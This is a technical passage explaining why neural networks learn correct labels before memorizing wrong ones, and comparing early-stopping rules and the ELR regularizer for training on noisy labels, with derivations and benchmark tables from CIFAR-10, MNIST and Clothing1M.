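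The proof by Li and colleagues requires the corruption level ρ to be at most δ/8 and the cluster radius ε₀ to be at most a constant times δλ²/K², where λ measures how well the network distinguishes the cluster centers. The network must also be wide enough, but the required width depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples. Under these conditions, with high probability, after T steps the network's output is closest to the correct class label for every input within ε₀ of a cluster center, including every mislabeled training point. T is proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, where ‖C‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of cluster centers, and is at most of order K/λ. Up to that time, the weights move no farther from their starting values than a constant times √(K/λ), plus a term that vanishes as ε₀ goes to zero.

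For two classes labeled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. The errors don't have to be random, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. The tolerance falls quickly with more classes because all the labels lie on one line, so adding classes puts them closer together. Ten evenly spaced classes have δ = 2/9, so the theorem covers noise rates of less than 3%. Real networks can tolerate far more noise than that, as the digit experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes showed.

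Li and colleagues also showed why memorization takes so long. If two points within ε₀ of each other have labels that differ by δ, a network that fits both must turn a small difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. To do this, its weights must move at least a distance of order δ/ε₀ from their starting values. With a fixed kernel, the squared distance needed to fit a set of labels can be calculated by squaring the label vector's component along each eigenvector, dividing by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and adding the results. In the two-cluster example, the squared distance is 1,000/495 for the true labels, so the weights must move about 1.4. For the noisy labels, it is 360/495 + 640/0.01, so they must move about 253.

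Li and colleagues found such a spectrum on real images, using a small network with about 270,000 parameters and 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles. They computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of K. Both before and after training, only 10 to 20 of the singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest one. In a fixed-kernel approximation, the patterns corresponding to the remaining singular values would take at least 100 times as long to learn as the fastest pattern.

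The data assumption is harder to justify. In *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) object that the proof needs each mislabeled example to have several correctly labeled ones at almost the same location, which real datasets often lack.

### Wrong labels as a smaller step size

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin instead compared the gradients of correctly labeled and mislabeled examples of the same class. For two classes, an example's gradient is (f − y)∇h, where f is the predicted probability, y is the label (0 or 1), and ∇h is the derivative of the network's raw score. Changing the label reverses the gradient's direction, because the label affects only f − y and f is always between 0 and 1. They proved for infinitely wide two-layer networks that the smaller the angle between two inputs, the more similar their ∇h at the start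 of training, and they observed the same relation in networks of up to five layers. Correctly labeled and mislabeled examples of a class should therefore have nearly opposite gradients when the angle between their inputs is small.

Suppose that in each class, the gradients from the mislabeled examples sum to exactly −α times the sum of those from the correctly labeled ones, with α less than 1. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin showed that gradient descent on the noisy labels then makes the same update as gradient descent on the true labels, but with its step size multiplied by (1 − α)/(1 + α). At the start of training, α is ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the noise rate, so this factor equals 1 − 2ε. With 20% of the labels wrong, training therefore starts as if all labels were correct and the steps were 60% as long. With 40% wrong, the steps are 20% as long.

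While α is below 1, each small enough step lowers the loss on the correctly labeled examples and raises it on the mislabeled ones. This changes the balance between the two sums, because examples the network already fits produce small gradients. For infinitely wide networks, the researchers proved that α grows at every step while it is below 1. When it reaches 1, the two sums cancel and the correct labels lose their advantage.

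Their experiments followed this course. In a network trained to tell handwritten 7s from 9s with 40% of the labels wrong, the gradient from correctly labeled examples was initially about 1.5 times as large as the gradient from mislabeled ones, as expected from the 60/40 split. The ratio fell to about 1 by the time test error reached its minimum, and the network then began to fit the wrong labels.

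With more classes, the majority of correct labels counts for more. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin treat a network with C classes as C yes-or-no classifiers, each of which starts with a probability of about 1/C. On the "cat" output, a cat with the correct label then pushes up with strength 1 − 1/C, while a cat with another label pushes down with strength only 1/C. The correct gradients are therefore larger by a factor of

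(C − 1)(1 − ε)/ε

With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the correct label is 36 times as common as any particular wrong label at a noise rate of 20%, and 2.25 times as common at 80%. This is consistent with the results of Baygorrea and Gomes, whose network assigned most mislabeled digits to their true class even at 80% noise.

The result assumes that the wrong gradients directly oppose the correct ones in every class. The researchers give reasons for this assumption but do not prove it for the whole early phase. It is roughly true when the label errors are random, because the mislabeled cats are then a random sample of all cats. It would fail if the mislabeled cats were mostly the blurred ones. The proof that α grows also requires an infinitely wide network, in which ∇h does not change during training. Such a network has a fixed kernel and cannot learn new features.

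### Networks that learn features

Practical networks learn features, so a proof for fixed kernels doesn't establish that they fit labels in the same order. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to different parts of an image. Each input has two patches. The first contains a fixed signal, μ for one class and −μ for the other, and the second contains random numbers unrelated to the class. Each training label is flipped with a constant probability below one half.

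The researchers split each filter's weights into a part along the signal and a part along the random patch of each training example. These parts measure how much the filter has learned of the general pattern and how much it has memorized of each example. The signal part grows with the total push from correctly labeled examples minus the total push from mislabeled ones. The part for a random patch grows only with the push from its own example, but random patches are much longer vectors than the signal. Han and colleagues compare the two with the quantity

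n‖μ‖²/(σ²d)

where n is the number of examples, ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, and σ²d is roughly the squared length of a random patch. They require this quantity to stay constant as the problem grows, so that learning the signal and memorizing the patches proceed at comparable speeds.

Under these conditions, they proved that training has two stages. At the end of the first, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabeled ones, and stopping there gives a very low test error. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, the memorized part overtakes the signal for a constant fraction of the training examples, all of them mislabeled, and the network reproduces their wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities. Without label noise, the same network fits all the training examples and still does well on new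 ones.

The test error in the second stage depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test input combines the signal of its own class with the random patch of some training example, with new random numbers of the same variance added to the patch. Han and colleagues intend these patches to represent features, such as backgrounds, that recur in real data without determining the class. Memorization is harmful on this test data because a memorized patch can reappear next to the signal of the opposite class. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the order of learning than for any general claim about how much memorization hurts.

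Han and colleagues also saw this order in a standard image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped. Training accuracy on the mislabeled examples, measured against their wrong labels, first fell and then rose to 100%. When they estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, airplane wings and car outlines stood out in the early epochs, and scattered background details later. The proof covers only random label flips and a two-layer network.

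Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, asked when a network that learns features begins to overfit. Their inputs are random vectors without clusters. The label is a number, calculated by applying a fixed function to the input's position along one hidden direction and adding random error. The network averages the outputs of m hidden units, each multiplied by its own output weight, and both layers train. The ratio of examples to parameters stays fixed, so larger networks also get more data. With small starting weights, training goes through three periods:

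| Training time | What the network does | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a constant, regardless of m | Finds the hidden direction | Falls together with training error |
| Much longer than that, but much shorter than m | Fits the training data a little better | Roughly constant |
| Of order m and beyond | Fits the random errors and loses the hidden direction | Rises |

To fit random errors in the labels, the network needs output weights with an average size of order √m. When the weights start small, growing that large takes time of order m, so larger networks overfit later even though they have more capacity. In the last period, the network adds exceptions to the rule it has learned, and its weights also largely lose their alignment with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". The test error ends up at the level of a method whose features don't depend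 on the data.

If the output weights start large, the network skips all or part of the feature-learning period and generalizes worse. In this model, the gap between learning and overfitting is long only if the network starts out simple.

Most of this analysis uses a technique from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. The results closely matched simulations of real two-layer networks. Without this approximation, Montanari and Urbani proved a weaker result. They bounded the gap between test and training error by a constant times (1 + t)²/√m, which rules out overfitting only at times much shorter than m^(1/4). For a network with m = 10,000 hidden units, m^(1/4) is 10, while the predicted time of overfitting is of order 10,000.

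### Simplicity or agreement?

These results may arise because the true rule is a simple function, or because many examples support it. Montanari and Urbani's analysis seems to support the first explanation, since a network with small weights can only represent simple functions and its weights grow slowly. The proof by Liu, Razavian and colleagues relies on the number of examples that support the rule.

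With a fixed kernel, both explanations depend on the same eigenvalues. A pattern has a large eigenvalue if it gives similar values to many similar examples. These examples reinforce one another, so the network learns the pattern quickly and with only a small change in the weights. Telling the explanations apart requires making the rule more complicated while keeping the agreement between examples, or removing the agreement while keeping the rule simple.

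In the first test, the 1,000 points form 20 tight clusters of 50, and a coin toss decides each cluster's true label. The labels have no overall pattern, and the boundaries between classes can wind between the clusters in any way. But each cluster pattern still has an eigenvalue of about 50, compared with 0.01 for the exceptions. If 10 labels in each cluster are wrong, the network learns the clusters by time 0.1 and doesn't start to give the mislabeled points the wrong sign until about time 47, just as before. Li and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, because it doesn't restrict which clusters belong to which class. Complexity matters somewhat, since more clusters require more training and a larger change in the weights, but the protection comes from agreement within each cluster.

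The same kernel shows how the number of supporting examples affects learning speed. Suppose a group of points have similarity 0.99 to one another and 0 to all other points. The table gives the time the network needs to remove 99% of the error.

| What the network has to learn | Eigenvalue | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The shared label of 500 points | 495 | 0.009 |
| The shared label of 50 points | 49.5 | 0.09 |
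| The shared label of 5 points | 4.96 | 0.9 |
| The label of one isolated point | 1 | 4.6 |
| An exception inside a tight group | 0.01 | 460 |

The first four tasks are about equally simple, but they take very different amounts of time to learn. In this model, an isolated point takes the same time whether its label is right or wrong, so a mislabeled picture with no similar pictures near it has no extra protection against being memorized. A wrong label inside a tight group is learned last, taking 100 times as long as an isolated point, because the network has to separate that point from nearly identical ones with a different label.

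*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) also distinguishes lack of support from complexity, using a linear model that learns one set of examples perfectly and then trains on a second set with no rare or mislabeled examples. The model eventually forgets the mislabeled and rare examples from the first set, the mislabeled ones much faster, but not the complex ones. So examples can be hard to learn for different reasons, and further training erases only those with little or no support from other examples.

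The second test needs a simple rule under which similar examples don't share labels, and modular addition is one. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so 6 is no more similar to 7 than to 90. Two different examples resemble each other only if they share a number in the same position, and then their correct answers always differ. For instance, 5 + 6 is 11 and 5 + 7 is 12. Similar examples therefore don't help the network fit the correct labels at the start of training. When Liu and Lu replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones from the first epochs on.

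## When should training stop?

Training on noisy labels should stop after the network has learned the patterns that many examples share and before it fits many individual wrong labels. The best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy on a correctly labeled test set, but people who train on noisy data usually lack correct labels. They can often find a nearly ideal epoch anyway, either by measuring accuracy on a held-out set with the same kind of wrong labels or by counting how many of the network's predictions change from one epoch to the next. Even at the best epoch, the network has not yet learned some of the correctly labeled examples.

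The training loss is the most obvious signal, but it keeps falling both while the network learns the correct labels and while it memorizes the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes tried stopping once the loss had fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. On MNIST with 20% symmetric noise, this rule gave a clean test accuracy 12.1 points below that of the best epoch, no better than training for all 200 epochs. The balance of gradients that Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin measured marks the best epoch, but checking it requires knowing which labels are wrong. The theorem by Li and colleagues guarantees a good stopping time for clustered data, but that time depends on properties of the clusters that nobody knows in advance for real photographs.

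### Checking against wrong labels

Practitioners usually decide when to stop with a validation set, a group of examples that they keep out of training and use to measure accuracy after each epoch. Suppose its labels have symmetric noise at the same rate as the training labels. An image with a correct label counts as a success when the network is right. An image with a wrong label counts as a success only when the network is wrong and happens to predict the same wrong class. With K classes, noise rate ε and true accuracy A, the expected measured accuracy is

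(1 − ε)A + (1 − A)ε/(K − 1)

Each extra point of true accuracy raises expected measured accuracy by 1 − εK/(K − 1) points. If the noise rate ε is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes, this factor is positive, so the epoch with the highest true accuracy also has the highest expected measured accuracy. The table shows the values for ten classes.

| Noise rate | Measured accuracy at 80% true accuracy | Measured accuracy at 90% true accuracy | Difference |
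|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 20% | 64.4% | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| 40% | 48.9% | 54.4% | 5.6 points |
| 60% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 3.3 points |
| 80% | 17.8% | 18.9% | 1.1 points |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, trained a classifier on MNIST with 36% symmetric label noise and found that its noisy and clean accuracies followed this straight line almost exactly from epoch to epoch.

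The validation set needs to be larger when its labels are very noisy. With 500 images at a noise rate of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points. This is larger than the difference in measured accuracy between a network that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. Some of this error cancels when we compare epochs, because every epoch is evaluated on the same images, but some remains.

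Validation accuracy can also be misleading under other kinds of noise. Under pair-flip noise at a rate of 40%, the measured accuracy is 0.6 times the true accuracy plus 0.4 times the share of images that the network assigns to the class their labels would flip to. A network with 90% true accuracy whose mistakes all fall on other classes measures 54%. A network with 80% true accuracy whose mistakes all follow the pair-flip pattern measures 56%, so the worse network scores higher. Toner and Storkey proved that symmetric noise below the (K − 1)/K limit is the only kind for which the model with the highest noisy accuracy is always the best one, whatever the data and the candidate models.

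They showed such a failure with decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of tests to the input. On data with 42% pair-flip noise, the tree depth that did best on the noisy validation labels had a clean accuracy 18% below that of the best depth. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, noisy validation did as well as clean validation in 93% of settings. This criterion was lenient, since it required only that the error bars from three runs overlap. In one setting that met it, noisy validation averaged 54% accuracy with a standard deviation of 28 points, against 75% for clean validation.

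Toner and Storkey don't fully explain why neural networks do so well here, but one of their results covers an ideal case. If the true label remains the most common one for every kind of input, the best possible classifier also scores highest on the noisy labels, so noisy validation would select it if training reached it. Networks near their best epoch may be close enough to this ideal for noisy validation to rank them correctly.

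The condition that the true label be the most common one matters in practice. On MNIST with class-dependent noise, noisy and clean validation gave nearly the same results up to a noise rate of 33%, where the true label stopped being the most common, and diverged immediately after that. The blurred cats described earlier also violate this condition because most of them are labeled "dog", so a network would score higher on a noisy validation set by calling them dogs.

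A stopping rule also needs a patience setting, the number of epochs to wait for an improvement before stopping. Toner and Storkey used ten. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, training to the end of the schedule gave higher accuracy than stopping early based on either noisy or clean validation data, for all six loss functions. In one case, accuracy was 89.6% with full training, 84.6% with noisy validation and 85.4% with clean validation. Accuracy must have risen again after the early stopping points, so more patience would have helped.

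### Stopping without a validation set

Every example in the validation set is one fewer to train on. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, measured this cost by training an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. When they held out 5% of the training set to choose the stopping epoch, the network reached 80.3% clean test accuracy. When they held out 30%, it reached 77.4%. Their own method, Label Wave, trains on all the data and reached 81.6%. It works as follows:

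1. After each epoch, record the network's top answer for every training image.
2. Count the images whose answer differs from the one in the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last k epochs to smooth out chance variation.
4. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low. After p epochs in a row without a new low, stop and return to the saved network.

The count falls while the network learns shared patterns, because its answers become more stable. It rises again when the network starts to fit wrong labels, which also disturbs its answers on many correctly labeled images. Yuan and colleagues found that, after the best epoch, the network had misclassified more than half of the correctly labeled images at least once in the last eight epochs. Much later the count falls a second time, as the network memorizes the labels and its answers stop changing. The rule therefore has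 to use the first low point, even if a later one is lower.

Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave with noise rates from 10% to 80%, several network designs, and the crowd workers' labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. In every test, the epoch it chose was less than one percentage point below the best epoch in accuracy. Label Wave can fail when the labels contain little or no noise, or when other training techniques prevent memorization, because the count may then never rise. Even a good stopping rule can't improve on the best epoch, which had an accuracy of only 46.8% with instance-dependent noise at a rate of 60%.

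Both approaches choose a single moment to stop training the whole network. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that when some labels are wrong, layers near the output reach their best state earlier than layers near the input and deteriorate more afterwards. They had expected this because the training signal starts at the output and works backward through the network. To test it, they trained ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs, froze it up to a chosen layer, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on correct labels. They used the resulting accuracy to measure how useful the frozen layers still were.

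Their method, progressive early stopping, trains the layers near the input for longest. On CIFAR-10 it has three stages:

1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs, then freeze all layers before the last block.
2. Reset the last block and the output layer to random values and train them for 7 epochs.
3. Freeze the last block as well, reset the output layer, and train it for 5 epochs.

Compared with stopping the whole network after 25 epochs, this method raised clean test accuracy from 82.6% to 85.9% at a symmetric noise rate of 20%, and from 70.8% to 75.9% at 50%. Under pair-flip noise at 45%, the gain was only 1.8 points, less than the variation between runs. The method takes little extra computing time, but it replaces one stopping time with three, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge need careful tuning. In their tests, training the later stages for 7 and 5 epochs worked best across the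 types of noise they tried. The method provides no way to choose these numbers for a new dataset without some kind of validation set.

### Comparing the rules

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on their MNIST runs with symmetric noise. They used half of the test set for validation and the other half to measure how far each rule's chosen epoch fell below the best one. Their own rule uses statistical complexity, a quantity from statistical physics that they calculate from the network's predicted probabilities for each example. It is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one measuring how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes and the other how far they are from an even spread. The product is zero when the network gives every class the same probability or is certain of one class, and it is largest somewhere in between. The rule picks the epoch at which the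 average complexity of the training examples peaks.

The table shows how many points of clean test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
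| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing (k = 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, k = 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

At noise rates of 20% and 40%, the complexity rule lost 0.2 to 0.4 points, about the same as noisy validation and Label Wave. At 60% and 80%, it failed badly, while noisy validation with 5,000 images and Label Wave without smoothing did best. The difference between those two was too small to tell which was better.

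The complexity rule failed at high noise because complexity peaked too late. As the noise rate rose from 20% to 80%, the best epoch came slightly earlier, but the complexity peak moved from about epoch 4 to epoch 32. When most labels are wrong, the network's probabilities stay spread over many classes until it starts to memorize. At 60% and 80% noise, complexity peaked only when the average probability of the network's top answer reached about 0.6, well into the memorization phase.

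Under pair-flip noise, the complexity rule stopped training too early instead. The network became confident so quickly that complexity typically peaked in the first epoch on MNIST, whatever the noise rate. Averaged over noise rates from 10% to 40%, the rule lost 4.7 points, compared with 0.7 for noisy validation with 1,000 images and 0.9 for Label Wave. On the small pictures of clothing, it lost 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 for noisy validation and 1.7 for Label Wave.

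The comparison favors noisy validation somewhat, because the validation images came from the test set and did not reduce the training data. Label Wave's results depend on its smoothing window. At 80% noise, averaging over five epochs instead of using each epoch's count directly increased its accuracy loss from 1.1 to 5.6 points, because smoothing delays the stop and accuracy drops quickly after its peak. These runs all used one plain network and artificial noise, but Yuan and colleagues also found that Label Wave stops close to the best epoch with deeper networks and some human labels.

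### What moves the best epoch

The best epoch to stop depends on the training settings, so one that worked in one experiment may be wrong in another. Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, trained a network to distinguish the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. Test accuracy rose until about epoch 20, stayed level until about epoch 40, and then fell. At epoch 75 they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the network memorized many more wrong labels. Large steps may keep undoing the fine adjustments needed to fit a single mislabeled image, while smaller steps let the network keep them. If so, reducing the learning rate soon after the best epoch would leave less time to stop before the network memorizes many wrong labels.

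Baygorrea and Gomes's results are consistent with this. With a constant learning rate, none of the runs with noisy labels in their main experiment had fitted 99.9% of the training labels after 200 epochs. With a learning rate that fell gradually, all the runs at noise rates up to 60% had done so.

A larger batch size means fewer training steps per epoch. With 40,000 images, a batch size of 64 gives 625 steps per epoch, and a batch size of 256 gives about 156. In the fixed-kernel model, progress depends on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At the same learning rate, the larger batch would therefore need about four times as many epochs to reach the start and end of the good period. Keeping the batch size at 64 and dividing the learning rate by four would have the same effect.

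That model also implies that changing the batch size or learning rate doesn't change the best accuracy, but in experiments it does. Yuan and colleagues found a best accuracy of 80.2% with a batch size of 64, 80.1% with 128 and 76.9% with 256. Reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered it from 80.1% to 72.6%. These figures don't show when accuracy peaks, but they do show that batch size and learning rate affect more than the speed of training.

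Larger networks should allow more time to stop, at least in Montanari and Urbani's analysis, where overfitting begins at a time proportional to the network's width. Evidence also suggests that some large networks don't need early stopping at all. But a larger network isn't necessarily more accurate at its best epoch. Yuan and colleagues' networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers reached best accuracies of 79.9%, 79.8%, 79.4% and 77.4%, respectively.

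### What stopping leaves unlearned

A network that stops training before it fits the wrong labels has usually not fitted all the correct ones either. After 25 epochs, the network of Bai and colleagues agreed with only 88.5% of the correct training labels at a symmetric noise rate of 20%, and with 75.2% at 50%. Progressive early stopping, which stops different layers at different times, raised these shares to 92.7% and 81.0%, so some of the shortfall came from stopping all the layers at once.

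The examples a network hasn't learned when training stops matter most if they represent rare cases that will appear again, as Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 cat and dog photographs each show a breed that appears nowhere else in the collection, and that each of these breeds makes up one in 10,000 new photographs. Together the breeds make up 5% of new photographs, so a network that hasn't learned any of the 500 and gets every new photograph of these breeds wrong loses 5 percentage points of accuracy. The real loss would be smaller, because unusual breeds often still look like cats or dogs.

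Stopping at a different time doesn't solve this problem. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, about 100 of the 500 single photographs have a wrong label. The fixed-kernel model fits isolated examples equally fast whether their labels are right or wrong, so stopping early enough to avoid fitting those 100 labels also prevents it from fitting the correct labels on the other 400.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage. If a group makes up 1% of the test images and the network's accuracy on it falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, about the same as the gap between a good stopping rule and the best epoch in the experiments above. A validation set measures the same average, so it gives little reason to continue training for a small group's sake.

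Yuan and colleagues also tried a training set with unequal class sizes and 40% symmetric noise. Label Wave came within 0.8 points of the best epoch's accuracy, which was only 56.0%. A loss function designed for unequal classes raised the best accuracy to 61.8%. Even a perfect stopping rule would have missed that improvement, though these averages don't show how much of it came from the rare classes.

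Lin and Bradic argue that some of the difficult examples are the ones a network needs most to learn fine distinctions. Their method keeps training beyond the early phase, but drops examples that the network has misclassified for several epochs in a row and gives more weight to the remaining difficult ones. They found that it was more accurate than even the best epoch of ordinary training.

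## Can training continue without memorizing the wrong labels?

Training can continue long after a network would normally start memorizing wrong labels if something counteracts their influence. Early-learning regularization (ELR) adds a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. Other methods drop suspicious examples, limit which parameters can change, or give each example an extra variable to fit the error in its label. With random errors, the better methods outperform ordinary training stopped at its best epoch. But they all rely on the network's early predictions, so early mistakes are hard to correct.

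### The ELR loss and its gradient

In the linear classifier that Liu and colleagues analyzed, correctly labeled examples lose influence on the gradient as the network fits them, and mislabeled ones take over. To prevent this, a method has to keep up the influence of the correct labels and cancel that of the wrong ones, without knowing which labels are which. ELR uses the network's early predictions in place of that knowledge. For one example, its loss is

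−log p_y + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Here p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and p_y is the probability it gives to the label in the data, so the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The target t is a list with one number per class, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The inner product ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the two lists class by class and adds up the results. It approaches 1 when p and t both put nearly all their weight on the same class. The logarithm then becomes very negative, so the network can lower its loss by matching the target.

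The target is a running average of the network's past outputs for that example. Each time the example comes up, once per epoch, the update is

t ← βt + (1 − β)p

with β between 0 and 1. For symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used β = 0.7, so about half the weight in the average comes from the last two epochs. The target starts as a list of zeros. Its entries add up to only 0.3 after one epoch and to 0.83 after five, so the new term phases itself in.

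With cross-entropy alone, an example pushes on the network's raw score for each class c with the strength p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. Gradient descent lowers a score when this coefficient is positive and raises it when it is negative. ELR changes the coefficient to p_c − y_c + λg_c. To find g_c, we need two derivatives, treating t as a constant. The derivative of ⟨p, t⟩ with respect to the score for class c is p_c(t_c − ⟨p, t⟩), and the derivative of log(1 − x) is −1/(1 − x). Multiplying them gives

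g_c = p_c (⟨p, t⟩ − t_c) / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, ⟨p, t⟩ is an average of the target's entries, weighted by p. If a class's entry is above this average, its g_c is negative, which raises the class's score.

Suppose that, in a three-class problem, an example of class 1 is mislabeled as class 2. The network's output is p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the target is t = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Then ⟨p, t⟩ = 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59, and for the true class g = 0.7 × (0.59 − 0.8)/0.41 = −0.36.

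| Coefficient | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 (on the label) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| g | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ELR with λ = 1 | 0.34 | −0.56 | 0.22 |
| ELR with λ = 3 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.46 |

Under cross-entropy, the wrong label pushes the score of the true class down with strength 0.70. ELR halves this push with λ = 1. With λ = 3, ELR reverses it, so the example now raises the score of its true class, and the pull toward the wrong label nearly disappears.

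For correctly labeled examples, the same term keeps the gradient from vanishing. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 98% and each of the other two 1%, and the target is (0.95, 0.025, 0.025). Cross-entropy alone gives a gradient of only −0.02 for the right class. With λ = 3, ELR makes it −0.81, about 40 times as large. If the term rewarded a large inner product directly, without the logarithm, it would add −0.05 instead of −0.79, because nothing would divide by the small number 1 − ⟨p, t⟩.

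### Why a Kullback-Leibler penalty fails

The more obvious way to keep a network's output close to a target is to penalize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This adds λ(p_c − t_c) to the coefficient. The added term is positive when the output p_c is above the target t_c and negative when it is below, whereas the sign of g depends on which class dominates the target.

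The difference hurts in both kinds of example. For the correctly labeled one above, the output of 0.98 is ahead of the target, as it usually is while the network is still improving, because the target is a running average that lags the output. The penalty then pushes the correct class down. For the mislabeled one, the penalty with λ = 3 only reduces the coefficient from 0.70 to 0.40, so the network keeps moving toward the wrong label and the target follows. The output and target can both stop changing only when they equal the label in the data, so a stronger penalty can delay memorization but can't prevent it.

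Liu and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 after relabeling 40% of the images at random. With a small λ, the network memorized much as it did under cross-entropy. With a larger λ, it first overfitted its own initial predictions, including the incorrect ones, and memorized the wrong labels later.

### Results in 2020

Liu and colleagues tested ELR on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They added either class-dependent noise or symmetric noise, which relabels a share of the images at random. On CIFAR-10, relabeling 80% of the images this way gives a noise rate of 72%. The table shows the accuracy of a 34-layer network on clean test data.

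| Training set and loss | 20% relabeled | 40% relabeled | 60% relabeled | 80% relabeled | Class-dependent, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ELR | 91.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 58.7 | 48.2 | 37.4 | 18.1 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ELR | 74.2 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 29.8 | 73.3 |

The gains are large, especially for class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100. Training details also matter. Using a learning rate that fell and jumped back up every ten epochs raised ELR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% relabeling from 73.9% to 80.7%.

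The researchers also built a more elaborate version, ELR+. It trains two networks and computes each one's targets from the other's outputs, using a running average of that other network's weights. It also uses mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They compared ELR+ with the highest accuracy that cross-entropy reached at any point in training, which is what a perfect stopping rule would achieve. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, cross-entropy peaked at 79.4%, against 93.8% for ELR+. With 80% redrawn, the figures were 62.9% and 91.1%. So continuing to train can give much higher accuracy than stopping at the best moment, although part of the gain comes from mixup, which reached 87.1% and 71.6% on its own.

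Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of ELR+ separately on CIFAR-10:

- At 40% relabeling, basic ELR reached 90.8% and the full combination 93.7%.
- At 80%, the same comparison gave 72.5% and 88.6%. Mixup alone added 8.9 points to basic ELR, weight averaging 4.0 and the second network 1.0.
- With the regularization term removed and only the targets kept, the targets themselves eventually fitted the wrong labels.
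- With β = 0, so that the target is just the current output, accuracy at 60% relabeling fell to 38%, about half of what cross-entropy reached. A likely reason is that the loss then amplifies whatever the network happens to guess at each moment, including its first guesses.

ELR still needs a validation set, because the team chose λ and β by accuracy on held-out data. On CIFAR-10 they used λ = 3 for symmetric noise and 1 for class-dependent noise, and on CIFAR-100 they used 7. They found that moderate changes made little difference.

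The gains were smaller on data with natural errors. Clothing1M contains a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Cross-entropy reached 69.1% accuracy on this dataset, ELR 72.9% and ELR+ 74.8%.

### How ELR ranks now

Newer methods have overtaken ELR on most benchmarks, usually by a few points. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared six semi-supervised methods, which train on some images without their labels. ELR+ ranked between fourth and last, depending on the setting. The table compares it with DivideMix, also from 2020, and Early Cutting+, the newest entry.

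| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELR+ | 93.8 | 92.2 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 71.7 |
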